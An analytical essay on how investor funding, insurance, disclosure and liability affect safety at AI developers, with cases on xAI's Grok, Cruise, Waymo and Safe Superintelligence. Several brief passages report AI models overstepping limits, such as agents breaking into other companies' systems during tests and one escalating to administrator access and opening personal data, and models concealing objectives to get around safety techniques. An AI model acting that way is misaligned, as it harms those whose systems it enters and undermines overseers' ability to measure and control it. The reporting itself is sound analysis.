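Slack, meaning money beyond what a firm needs to keep operating, can pay for safety. But when a firm can earn more from its output, each week of caution costs it more, so an AI developer has more to lose by delaying a model's release. A boom brings both slack and this pressure, because investors pay more for AI companies when they expect selling AI to be more profitable. If such expectations caused most of the rise in valuations in 2026, the industry's position resembles that of a gold mine when the price of gold rises. If capital had only become cheaper to raise, with no change in expected profits, the industry would be more like the polluters that became cleaner with mutual fund money.

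Companies also have more reason to hurry when they expect an opportunity to be short-lived. Metal prices rise and fall, so a mining company has a reason to dig while prices are high. An AI developer has a similar reason to hurry if it believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry. It would lose little by releasing six months later if it expected to sell just as much.

Advertising pays for much of the AI work at Google and Meta, so their advertising businesses are somewhat like sister mines. If advertising profits rose for reasons unrelated to AI and the companies' AI laboratories then tested more thoroughly, that would suggest that a lack of money had limited testing. But two companies would provide very little data, and either might spend the extra profit on more computing power.

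Firms may offset some of the safety they gain from financial slack by taking more risk. Charles and colleagues note that if better equipment makes fast digging less dangerous, a mining company may dig faster. Similarly, an AI developer with good monitoring software may feel able to release a model sooner.

Investors' targets are a separate source of pressure. Charles and colleagues cite Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, who found in 2017 that listed companies that barely met earnings expectations had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Listed AI developers now have to meet such expectations, and private ones have to show revenue figures before their next funding round.

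### How far the findings apply to AI

Extra money probably improves safety less as a firm gets richer. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, and an AI developer that raises tens of billions of dollars can afford almost any test that exists. It may still have little money to spare if it has promised those funds to suppliers of computing power. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model is more like the firms in these studies, and a funding shortage could easily force it to lay off the one employee who checks the chatbot's answers.

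Researchers would struggle to detect effects of this size in AI. Rose's 726 airline-years of data included roughly 980 accidents, but the fatal ones, about 120, were too few for a precise estimate on their own. Five AI developers over five years would provide 25 observations. Mines must report their injuries every quarter, and the US government keeps an inventory of toxic releases, but no AI register is as complete. A study of AI companies that found no relation between funding and harm would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

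Who gets hurt also matters, because an injured miner costs the mine money, which gives a mine with spare cash a selfish reason to prevent the injury. An AI developer may have no such reason to protect people whom fraudsters deceive using its model. The developer still has a reason to hurry, because the prize is bigger, so the balance between haste and safety could be worse for harm to outsiders than it was in mining. The toxic waste studies are more encouraging, since companies did spend money to protect outsiders, but regulators could fine those companies.

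A company's rate of minor injuries is a poor guide to its risk of a rare disaster. After the Texas City explosion, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing falls from ladders takes different work from preventing explosions, so a company can improve at one while neglecting the other. An AI developer could similarly spend its spare resources on reducing the wrong answers that customers complain about, and do nothing about dangers that could cause a catastrophe.

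## AI companies compared: funding, conduct and consequences

Most of the richest AI developers have the best safety practices, according to the ranking that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. We would expect the opposite if abundant capital made developers careless. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have raised more from investors than any other AI developer, came first and second of nine. But xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, raised $20 billion in a single round and came seventh.

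### Money and safety scores

The table lists each company's score, out of 4.3, and its main source of money. The amounts are only roughly comparable because Google, Meta and Alibaba can fund AI from their other businesses instead of raising money for it.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | About $125 billion from investors before its 2026 listing |
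| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | About $160 billion from investors in 2025 and early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Alphabet, whose yearly profit exceeds $100 billion |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Its own profits, about $60 billion a year |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | About $1.8 billion, including its January 2026 listing |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | Alibaba, which pledged about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing |
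| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | $20 billion from investors in January 2026, then SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund (amount undisclosed) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | About $3 billion from investors by late 2025 |

The companies with the least funding scored poorly, as expected if funding improves safety. Among the rest, funding is a much weaker predictor of scores. Alibaba's pledge is about 30 times what Z.ai has raised, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

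The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The score is the average of their grades.

Most of the evidence comes from what the companies choose to publish, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of them records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the experts more evidence to credit. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, which may partly explain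 its fall from a D to an F.

The index also has no indicator for how long a company tested a model before releasing it, the behaviour that matters most to premise 4, which claims that capital rewards speed more than caution. A rich company can afford to hire people to write a detailed safety policy and still hurry its releases. The four companies that the panel criticised for weakening their promises to pause were also the four highest scorers.

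Nine companies are too few to show that money causes anything. Five of them depend mainly on outside investors. Ranked by the amounts in the table, these five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai; ranked by safety, they are Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral. The two rankings are similar (the rank correlation is 0.6), but a random safety ranking would match at least this closely about 18% of the time.

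Even a perfect match could have other causes. The companies with the most capable models attract the most money and also have the most dangers to test for. All four leaders are American, and the experts had more documents about them than about the Chinese companies. Caution may also attract money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, before their new company had raised any money.

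Comparing each company's grades over time avoids some of these problems. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, Anthropic raised $95 billion and kept its C+, OpenAI raised $122 billion and fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell to an F. Large sums therefore brought no visible improvement in half a year. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell without raising sums of that size. The institute had also added a panel member and new indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a change of one grade may reflect the new marking more than the company's conduct.

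### Grok's image editor

xAI is the best candidate for a careless company that money protected. In late December 2025 it let people edit photographs with Grok on the social network X, which it also owned. Users soon discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs without their consent. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images of adults and minors, mostly women and girls. She also reports that Elon Musk, who controls the company, at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users.

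On 6 January 2026, while this was going on, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, a third more than its target. It listed Grok's image generator among the year's achievements and reported about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok. Nvidia and Cisco, which both sell equipment for data centres, took part as strategic investors.

Governments reacted faster than investors. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI then limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying users.

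On 2 February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Sacra gives the price as $250 billion in shares, about 9% more than the $230 billion at which investors had valued xAI four weeks earlier. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. It sold shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to China Daily's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at $1.77t valuation* (2026). The shares rose 19% on the first day of trading, taking the company's value to about $2.1 trillion, according to HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

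Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and that it misled the public in January about its repairs. Virginia also alleges that restricting the tool to paying users didn't stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

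The company, which now calls its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames users who deliberately broke its rules. It said that sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it "acted promptly to tighten its protections". It reports offenders to the police, and in July it sued a user it accused of making sexual images of children. But Harrison Dupré notes that the US clearing house for such reports found more than 90% of xAI's referrals useless because they lacked key information.

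### Did investors price the harm?

The January round is a poor test of whether investors cared about the harm. CNBC had reported the $230 billion valuation in November, a month before anyone could edit photographs on X, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that the deal had been in the works for months. Investors had probably settled the price before the harm began. As far as the reported figures show, they didn't insist on a discount afterwards, but they had only about two weeks to do so.

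Investors had already seen a warning in July 2025, when xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler on X and the company apologised. Musk had valued the combined company at $113 billion when xAI bought X that March, and by November investors were discussing twice that amount. Their hopes for xAI's growth outweighed any concern about the July posts.

The merger price reveals even less, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

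SpaceX's stock-market listing should be the best test, since by June investors had months of bad news and a legal document describing it. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April that the company had warned it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, adds that Grok's "Spicy" image mode carried heightened risks, including nonconsensual imagery, and that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores. SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), though only part of that was for Grok. The AI business was spending about $500 million on data centres and equipment every six days.

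Even this test can't detect a penalty of a plausible size. Suppose investors expected the images to cost SpaceX $5 billion, about ten times the litigation reserve. That would take 38 cents off a $135 share, but the shares rose by $26 on the first day. The same $5 billion would have been over 2% of xAI's value as a separate company. The merger therefore hid any signal that xAI's own share price might have carried, as premise 3 describes. An investor group, SOC, also complained that the prospectus left out important information about staff departures at xAI and the value of its assets (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

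Investors may also have been right to expect the images to hardly affect SpaceX's profits, even if they abhorred them. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, so it would have to prove about 8.4 million violations to cost SpaceX 1% of its market value on the first day of trading. If investors were right, the argument fails mainly at premise 1, because the market never imposed a penalty large enough to require capital to cover it.

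### If xAI had been short of money

The evidence for premise 2, that money kept xAI from shrinking or reforming, is mixed. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it lost another $2.5 billion and spent $7.7 billion on data centres and equipment. At that rate, the January money would have lasted about six months. Sacra estimates that xAI's own annualized revenue, excluding X's advertising, was only about $500 million at the end of 2025. Without investors, xAI would have had to stop most of its construction within months or find another backer.

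xAI was also backed by SpaceX, whose satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. That wouldn't have covered the AI losses, but SpaceX's listing then raised $75 billion, and the company named AI computing first among its plans for the money. Shareholders have little power to demand changes, since Musk holds most of the votes. A soft budget constraint could arise under these conditions. As is usually the case, though, there is no evidence that xAI's managers released the image editor with weak safeguards because they expected someone to cover the cost.

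Scarce money alone probably wouldn't have prevented the harm. xAI's image editor was already running, and a halt in construction wouldn't have removed it. Tiny companies with no famous investors have sold apps that undress people in photographs for years. xAI's version was so damaging because it was part of a social network with hundreds of millions of users, which Musk had bought in 2022, before xAI existed.

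A shortage of capital might have made things worse. If Virginia is right that xAI weakened its safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, a poorer xAI would have needed those users more and had fewer people to repair the tool. On the other hand, a company that depended on a sceptical new investor in January might have had to switch the editor off before receiving the money, but only if that investor cared about the images or feared what governments would do about them.

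The case does fit premise 4 in one respect. xAI told investors about its users and its image generator but didn't mention safeguards in the same announcement. If the allegations are true, the company sacrificed caution for the growth it advertised to investors. But a company funded by advertising and subscriptions would also have wanted more users, so investors aren't solely to blame.

### Cruise and Waymo

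Driverless cars provide a clearer case of selection, because Cruise, which was careless, closed, while Waymo, its more careful rival, grew. Both had wealthy parent companies. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet.

Cruise delayed its launch even though its funding contract gave it a reason to launch quickly. In 2018 the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion through its Vision Fund, but it held back $1.35 billion until Cruise's cars were ready for commercial service. Cruise abandoned its plan to launch in 2019 because it wanted more testing, and it didn't open driverless rides to the public until February 2022, more than two years later than planned. A month later GM bought SoftBank's stake and provided the $1.35 billion itself.

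The pressure on Cruise seems to have come later, from its race with Waymo. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding into other cities. That November, insiders told the *New York Times* that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft.

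On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to show officials the whole video of the crash, though the internet connection was poor in some meetings, but hadn't pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report with federal regulators.

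Cruise's fines came to about $2 million, and GM could have kept paying fines of that size indefinitely. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, Vogt resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. It also cut its estimate of its share value by more than half. GM put in another $850 million in June 2024, then stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

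Premise 2 is therefore half right about Cruise. GM's money kept the company in business for 14 months after the crash, but it couldn't sustain the risky practice, because regulators took the cars off the road within 22 days. GM withdrew its funding later, after the suspension had left Cruise well behind Waymo. GM had shown no sign of leaving before the crash, despite losses of billions of dollars, and it might have continued for years if California had done nothing.

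Premise 3 fits less well, because the funding did not conceal the crash. Cruise's account of the crash misled officials for a few weeks, and they found out because they could demand the video. Before the crash, though, Cruise had published figures in which its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. Even if those figures were accurate, they could have missed a rare failure like the dragging.

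Waymo is strong evidence that abundant capital can go with careful work. It spent more than a decade on development before offering driverless rides to the general public. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). That is still too few miles to establish much about deaths, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three.

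Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Two months later, investors gave it $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The timing resembles xAI's, but an investor who believed Waymo's safety figures could see the school bus incidents as a fault in a system that was preventing injuries overall. A large funding round after an incident therefore doesn't show, on its own, that investors are indifferent to safety.

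In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune also reports. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which maintains that nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. California still allowed the cars on city streets, where Waymo gives most of its half a million or more rides a week. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them before the repair was finished, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

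Outside California, Waymo itself decided to pause, and a rich parent company makes such decisions easier. This counts against a simple version of premise 4. Waymo's losses from the delay were also modest, because it could keep selling rides on other roads and Cruise, its closest American rival in 2023, no longer existed. If Cruise had still been competing for the same passengers, Waymo might have found it harder to stop.

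Investors did some selecting between these companies, but mostly after regulators had made one of them a worse investment. Regulators could do that because crashes happen in public, victims know which car hit them, and a state can withdraw a permit. No agency issues comparable permits for chatbots, though a government can still act quickly when it wants to. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic, which had the best safety score, thus lost a product for a time, while xAI, which had an F, sold shares to the public the same month. The department was responding to what the model could do, so its order did little to reward careful companies over careless ones.

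### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has used investors' money to operate without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Its only planned product is a safe AI far more capable than people, and it promised to "scale in peace", without frequent releases or competition for leaderboard rankings, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) recounts.

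Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $32 billion the next year. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), or more than $200 million for each of the 33 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

Nvidia then invested in SSI too. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI called the sum "substantial" and expected it to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount, though 智东西 relays press reports of $5 billion. SSI still had no revenue and no plan to sell products soon.

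SSI is the best counterexample to premise 4. A company with no customers loses no sales when it waits, so a month's delay mainly adds a month's expenses and the risk that a rival gets there first. SSI can wait only because its investors are patient. Under a hard budget constraint, it would have had to sell something by now. But few founders could raise money on such terms. Most have to show revenue by their Series A, whereas Sutskever raised billions on his reputation.

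It is much harder to show that the waiting has made anything safer. SSI has published no research, and the institute's index, which covers companies that have released leading models, doesn't grade it. Its investors may know how much of its work concerns safety, but the public doesn't. Outsiders can infer very little from its $32 billion valuation except that some investors admire Sutskever, which is the problem described in premise 3.

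Postponing a product also doesn't necessarily postpone the danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems were taking a test, not serving customers. A company that develops a powerful system in secret could have a similar accident, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. Sutskever himself has moved somewhat towards gradual release, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on letting the world see powerful AI in stages.

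Premise 2 is untested here, because SSI has had no known safety failure for its backers to pay for. If one occurs, Nvidia's arrival as a backer might matter, because a chip maker has its own reasons to keep a customer in business.

The money may already be changing SSI's plans. According to 机器之心, the investor Gavin Baker said in early August 2026 that SSI would release its first model that month. Globes also expected an announcement soon (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). No release seems to have followed by early December. SSI may have held the model back for safety tests, the model may have disappointed, or Baker may have been wrong. If SSI reaches its target for computing power in the summer of 2027, its bills will be far larger than when it promised to work without commercial pressure, and it will need either sales or another round of funding from very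 patient investors.

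## Ways to make funding depend on safe practice

Investors already attach conditions to their money, but mostly to push companies to sell a product. SoftBank withheld more than half of its investment in Cruise until the cars were ready for commercial service, and most founders need revenue before a Series A. Investors could add safety conditions to the same contracts. Insurers, stock-market regulators and lawmakers could also make funding more expensive for careless companies without reducing how much careful ones can raise.

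### Safety milestones

Under a safety milestone, an investor pays in instalments and releases the later ones only if the company meets an agreed safety standard. For example, an investor might pay $500 million now and another $500 million once outside testers have tried and failed to get help with a biological weapon from the company's new model. A willing investor can set these terms without a new law. Adekoya (2025), a short review of four large American venture firms, recommends such milestones but finds that few venture firms have an explicit public policy on AI safety.

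One of the largest staged deals in AI seems to reward commercial results rather than safe practice. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". If those milestones are sales targets, they make delay more expensive for Anthropic.

The deal also shows that a backer can get good terms even when investors are competing to buy in. Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at over $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Five billion dollars buys about 1.4% of a company valued at $350 billion, but only about 0.6% of one valued at $800 billion. Amazon may have gotten the lower price because Anthropic needs its computing power. As far as the public knows, Amazon used its bargaining power to get cheap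 shares rather than to require safety tests.

An investor with only money to offer has less power. Suppose a company worth $10 billion misses its milestone, and another fund will supply the missing $500 million at a valuation 5% lower. Missing the milestone then costs the existing owners only about $25 million, or nothing if the other fund pays full price. Even without a rival fund, the first investor may pay to protect what it has already put in. Letting an outside tester decide whether the company met the milestone doesn't solve this, because the investor and the company can rewrite their contract if both agree.

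### What investors can check

Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that investors, insurers, auditors and large buyers can push AI companies towards safe practice alongside regulation. As part of due diligence, investors would examine a company's legal risks, security and models as well as its accounts before buying a stake, and would give a careless company less money or none.

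Tomei and colleagues write the value of an investment to a cautious investor as

RAV = *E*(*X*) − λσ(*X*)

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) its standard deviation and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose a careless developer has an expected return of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, against 110 and 30 for a careful one. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values them at 90 and 95 and chooses the careful developer. With a λ of 0.2 the values are 108 and 104, and the careless developer gets the money. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when AI is in fashion. Due diligence may therefore fail in a boom even if it reveals the exact risks.

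The proposal also assumes that investors can observe safety. Tomei and colleagues concede that developers know much more than investors do, and they want companies to publish standardised information about their systems. But developers may not know how safe their systems are either, and an investor with a few weeks to decide won't discover what the developer's own researchers can't. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

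A company's conduct is easier to check than the safety of its models. An investor can ask who can stop a release, how long the last model spent in testing, what access outside testers had, and what changed after the last incident. The investor can identify a careless company from the answers, but can't use them to establish that a model is safe. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a company's conduct but not for the danger of its product.

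Tomei and colleagues' example of investor influence, the oil company BP, is weak. After its Deepwater Horizon well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil in 2010, BP lost 55% of its market value and paid $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with the reforms that followed. But investors had failed to prevent the spill, and they reacted when the law had made it expensive, so the case is better evidence for liability than for investor pressure. One of the reforms, a shift of $5 billion a year towards renewable energy, has little to do with drilling safely, and BP largely reversed it in 2025.

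Thorough checks also put an investor at a disadvantage. A founder with several offers can choose a fund that wants three days with the model over one that wants three weeks. Investors could remove this disadvantage by agreeing on a common minimum, but any of them could win deals by breaking the agreement.

Some investors instead fund companies that sell safety products. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund backs start-ups that sell protection against cyberattacks or set insurance standards for AI agents. This gives developers better tools but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston accepts that the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

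### Disclosure when companies list shares

In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A company that admits to careless practices should therefore get a lower price for its shares. The SEC, which enforces the rule, could require every AI company to report the same facts about safety.

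*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In it, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

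Reports of actual incidents help investors more than general warnings, which any AI company could copy. SpaceX's warning about Grok's "Spicy" mode was fairly specific, but investors still bought its shares eagerly.

Disclosure can make caution look like a risk, which may lead shareholders to want less testing. Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

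The most serious weakness is that a prospectus covers harm only as a cost to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. Anthropic already has some duty of this kind. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report regularly on how it has done so. Chakravorti objects that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A fuller statement would mainly help regulators and courts.

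Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because plaintiffs can quote a candid warning in court. Anthropic told investors that its own statements could be used this way.

### What insurers cover now

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to charge careless companies more and to demand precautions. But many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed such exclusions in 2026.

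Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS, so the insurer could refuse to pay if a plaintiff merely claimed that AI was involved.

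Nobody yet knows how many policies will contain these exclusions. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to use it, and older policies that don't mention AI may still cover AI-related losses. A few specialists sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than agreed, Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million.

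These sums are tiny for a leading developer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks in late 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Insurers limit cover partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year. If all the customers use the same model and suffer their losses together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

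### What passing an audit is worth

Suppose an insurer charges a developer 4% a year for $500 million of cover, or 1% if it passes a safety audit. Passing cuts the premium from $20 million to $5 million and saves $15 million a year. With *K* as the amount of cover, *r*₀ and *r*₁ as the two rates, *A* as the cost of the audit and any repairs, and *t* months of delay at *c* a month, passing pays for itself within a year if

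(*r*₀ − *r*₁)*K* > *A* + *tc*

If the audit costs $2 million and delays a release by half a month, and each month of delay costs $30 million, the company spends $17 million to save $15 million.

The table applies the same saving to two invented companies and a third that spends money at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The third company is assumed to lose 2% of its revenue for as long as a model is delayed.

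| Company | Yearly spending | Saving as a share of spending | Cost of delay per month | Delay the saving would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot company | $60 million | 25% | $1 million | 15 months |
| Mid-sized developer | $2 billion | 0.75% | $30 million | 15 days |
| Leading developer | $70 billion | 0.02% | $113 million | 4 days |

The leading developer spends $15 million in under two hours, so the discount will hardly affect its decisions. For the saving to pay for a month's delay, the insurer would have to offer the same discount on about $3.8 billion of cover, more than 12 times what OpenAI reportedly had. The small company has a strong reason to pass, but if it must buy this cover and fails, the premium will take a third of its budget. Any requirement would need to vary with the harm a product could do.

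The discount also gives the insurer little reason to look for catastrophic dangers, because it pays at most $500 million whether an accident causes $500 million or $50 billion in damage.

Companies might also treat the audit as paperwork, as happened to some extent in cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 study by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

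Audits are more reliable when the company doesn't choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. This could work for AI audits too, but auditors can measure pollution more reliably than they can measure whether a model would deceive its users.

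### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Lawmakers can require companies to buy insurance before they operate, as most American states do with drivers. California already requires companies that test or run driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. But $5 million may not cover even one serious injury, since Cruise reportedly paid at least $8 million to a pedestrian its car dragged.

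Whether compulsory insurance makes companies safer depends on whether the insurer can verify their precautions. Take the earlier example of a company worth $1 billion whose owners would skip $30 million of tests, although these would halve the 2% chance of a $5 billion accident. If the law requires $5 billion of cover and the insurer can verify the tests, a fair premium falls from $100 million to $50 million, so the company runs them. If the insurer can't verify the tests, it charges the same either way and the company skips them. The owners then have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance. Shavell drew the same distinction in a 2005 paper on compulsory insurance. If insurers will sell only $300 million of cover, verified tests save $3 million in premiums on top of the $10 million they were already worth to the owners, and the $13 million total is still less than the $30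 million the tests cost.

Nuclear insurance offers a way to raise more money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American operator buys private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund if any operator has an accident whose losses exceed its coverage. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear operators. CSIS objects that reactors are few, are in known locations and have one regulator, while a fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A shared fund would give careful developers a reason to report careless ones, though it would also make them pay for a rival's mistakes.

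CSIS also wants the government to prepare to cover the largest losses. Giving developers that protection for free would soften their budget constraints further.

A minimum capital rule would instead make the company keep its own money available for victims. If the company in the example had to hold $5 billion, its owners could lose the full amount, and the tests would be worth $50 million to them. The rule works even if no insurer understands the product, but it excludes everyone who can't raise $5 billion, including careful companies.

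The richest developers could easily comply. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has well over $100 billion on hand, but also that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The rule would therefore have to keep suppliers and lenders from claiming the reserve before victims do. A boom is the cheapest time to introduce such a rule, because investors will supply the reserve on good terms.

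### Liability for owners and backers

Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, even if the company can't pay its victims. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that each shareholder pay part of any unpaid damages, in proportion to their stake. California had a similar rule for company debts until 1931. In the example, the accident leaves $4 billion unpaid after the company has lost everything, so an investor with 20% of the shares would owe $800 million. Together the owners would bear the whole $5 billion, so they would want the tests.

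There is good evidence that owners respond to liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies spent less on pollution control. However, a parent company can give its subsidiary orders, which most investors in AI developers can't.

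If courts hold only controlling investors liable, investors have a reason not to supervise the companies they fund. Amazon already describes itself as a minority investor without representation on Anthropic's board or trust, according to the Miami Herald (2026). American banks faced this problem in 1990, when an appeals court suggested that a lender could owe clean-up costs if it had the power to influence how a borrower handled hazardous waste. Banks objected that this penalised them for monitoring borrowers, and Congress narrowed the rule in 1996.

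Making shareholders liable in proportion to their shares avoids that problem, but the damages are hard to collect. A fund could hold each AI investment through a separate company with no other assets, or sell before the harm appeared. Victims might have to pursue thousands of shareholders in many countries. This measure is also the most likely of those discussed here to make capital scarce for all developers, because a pension fund that could lose far more than it invested might avoid even the careful ones.

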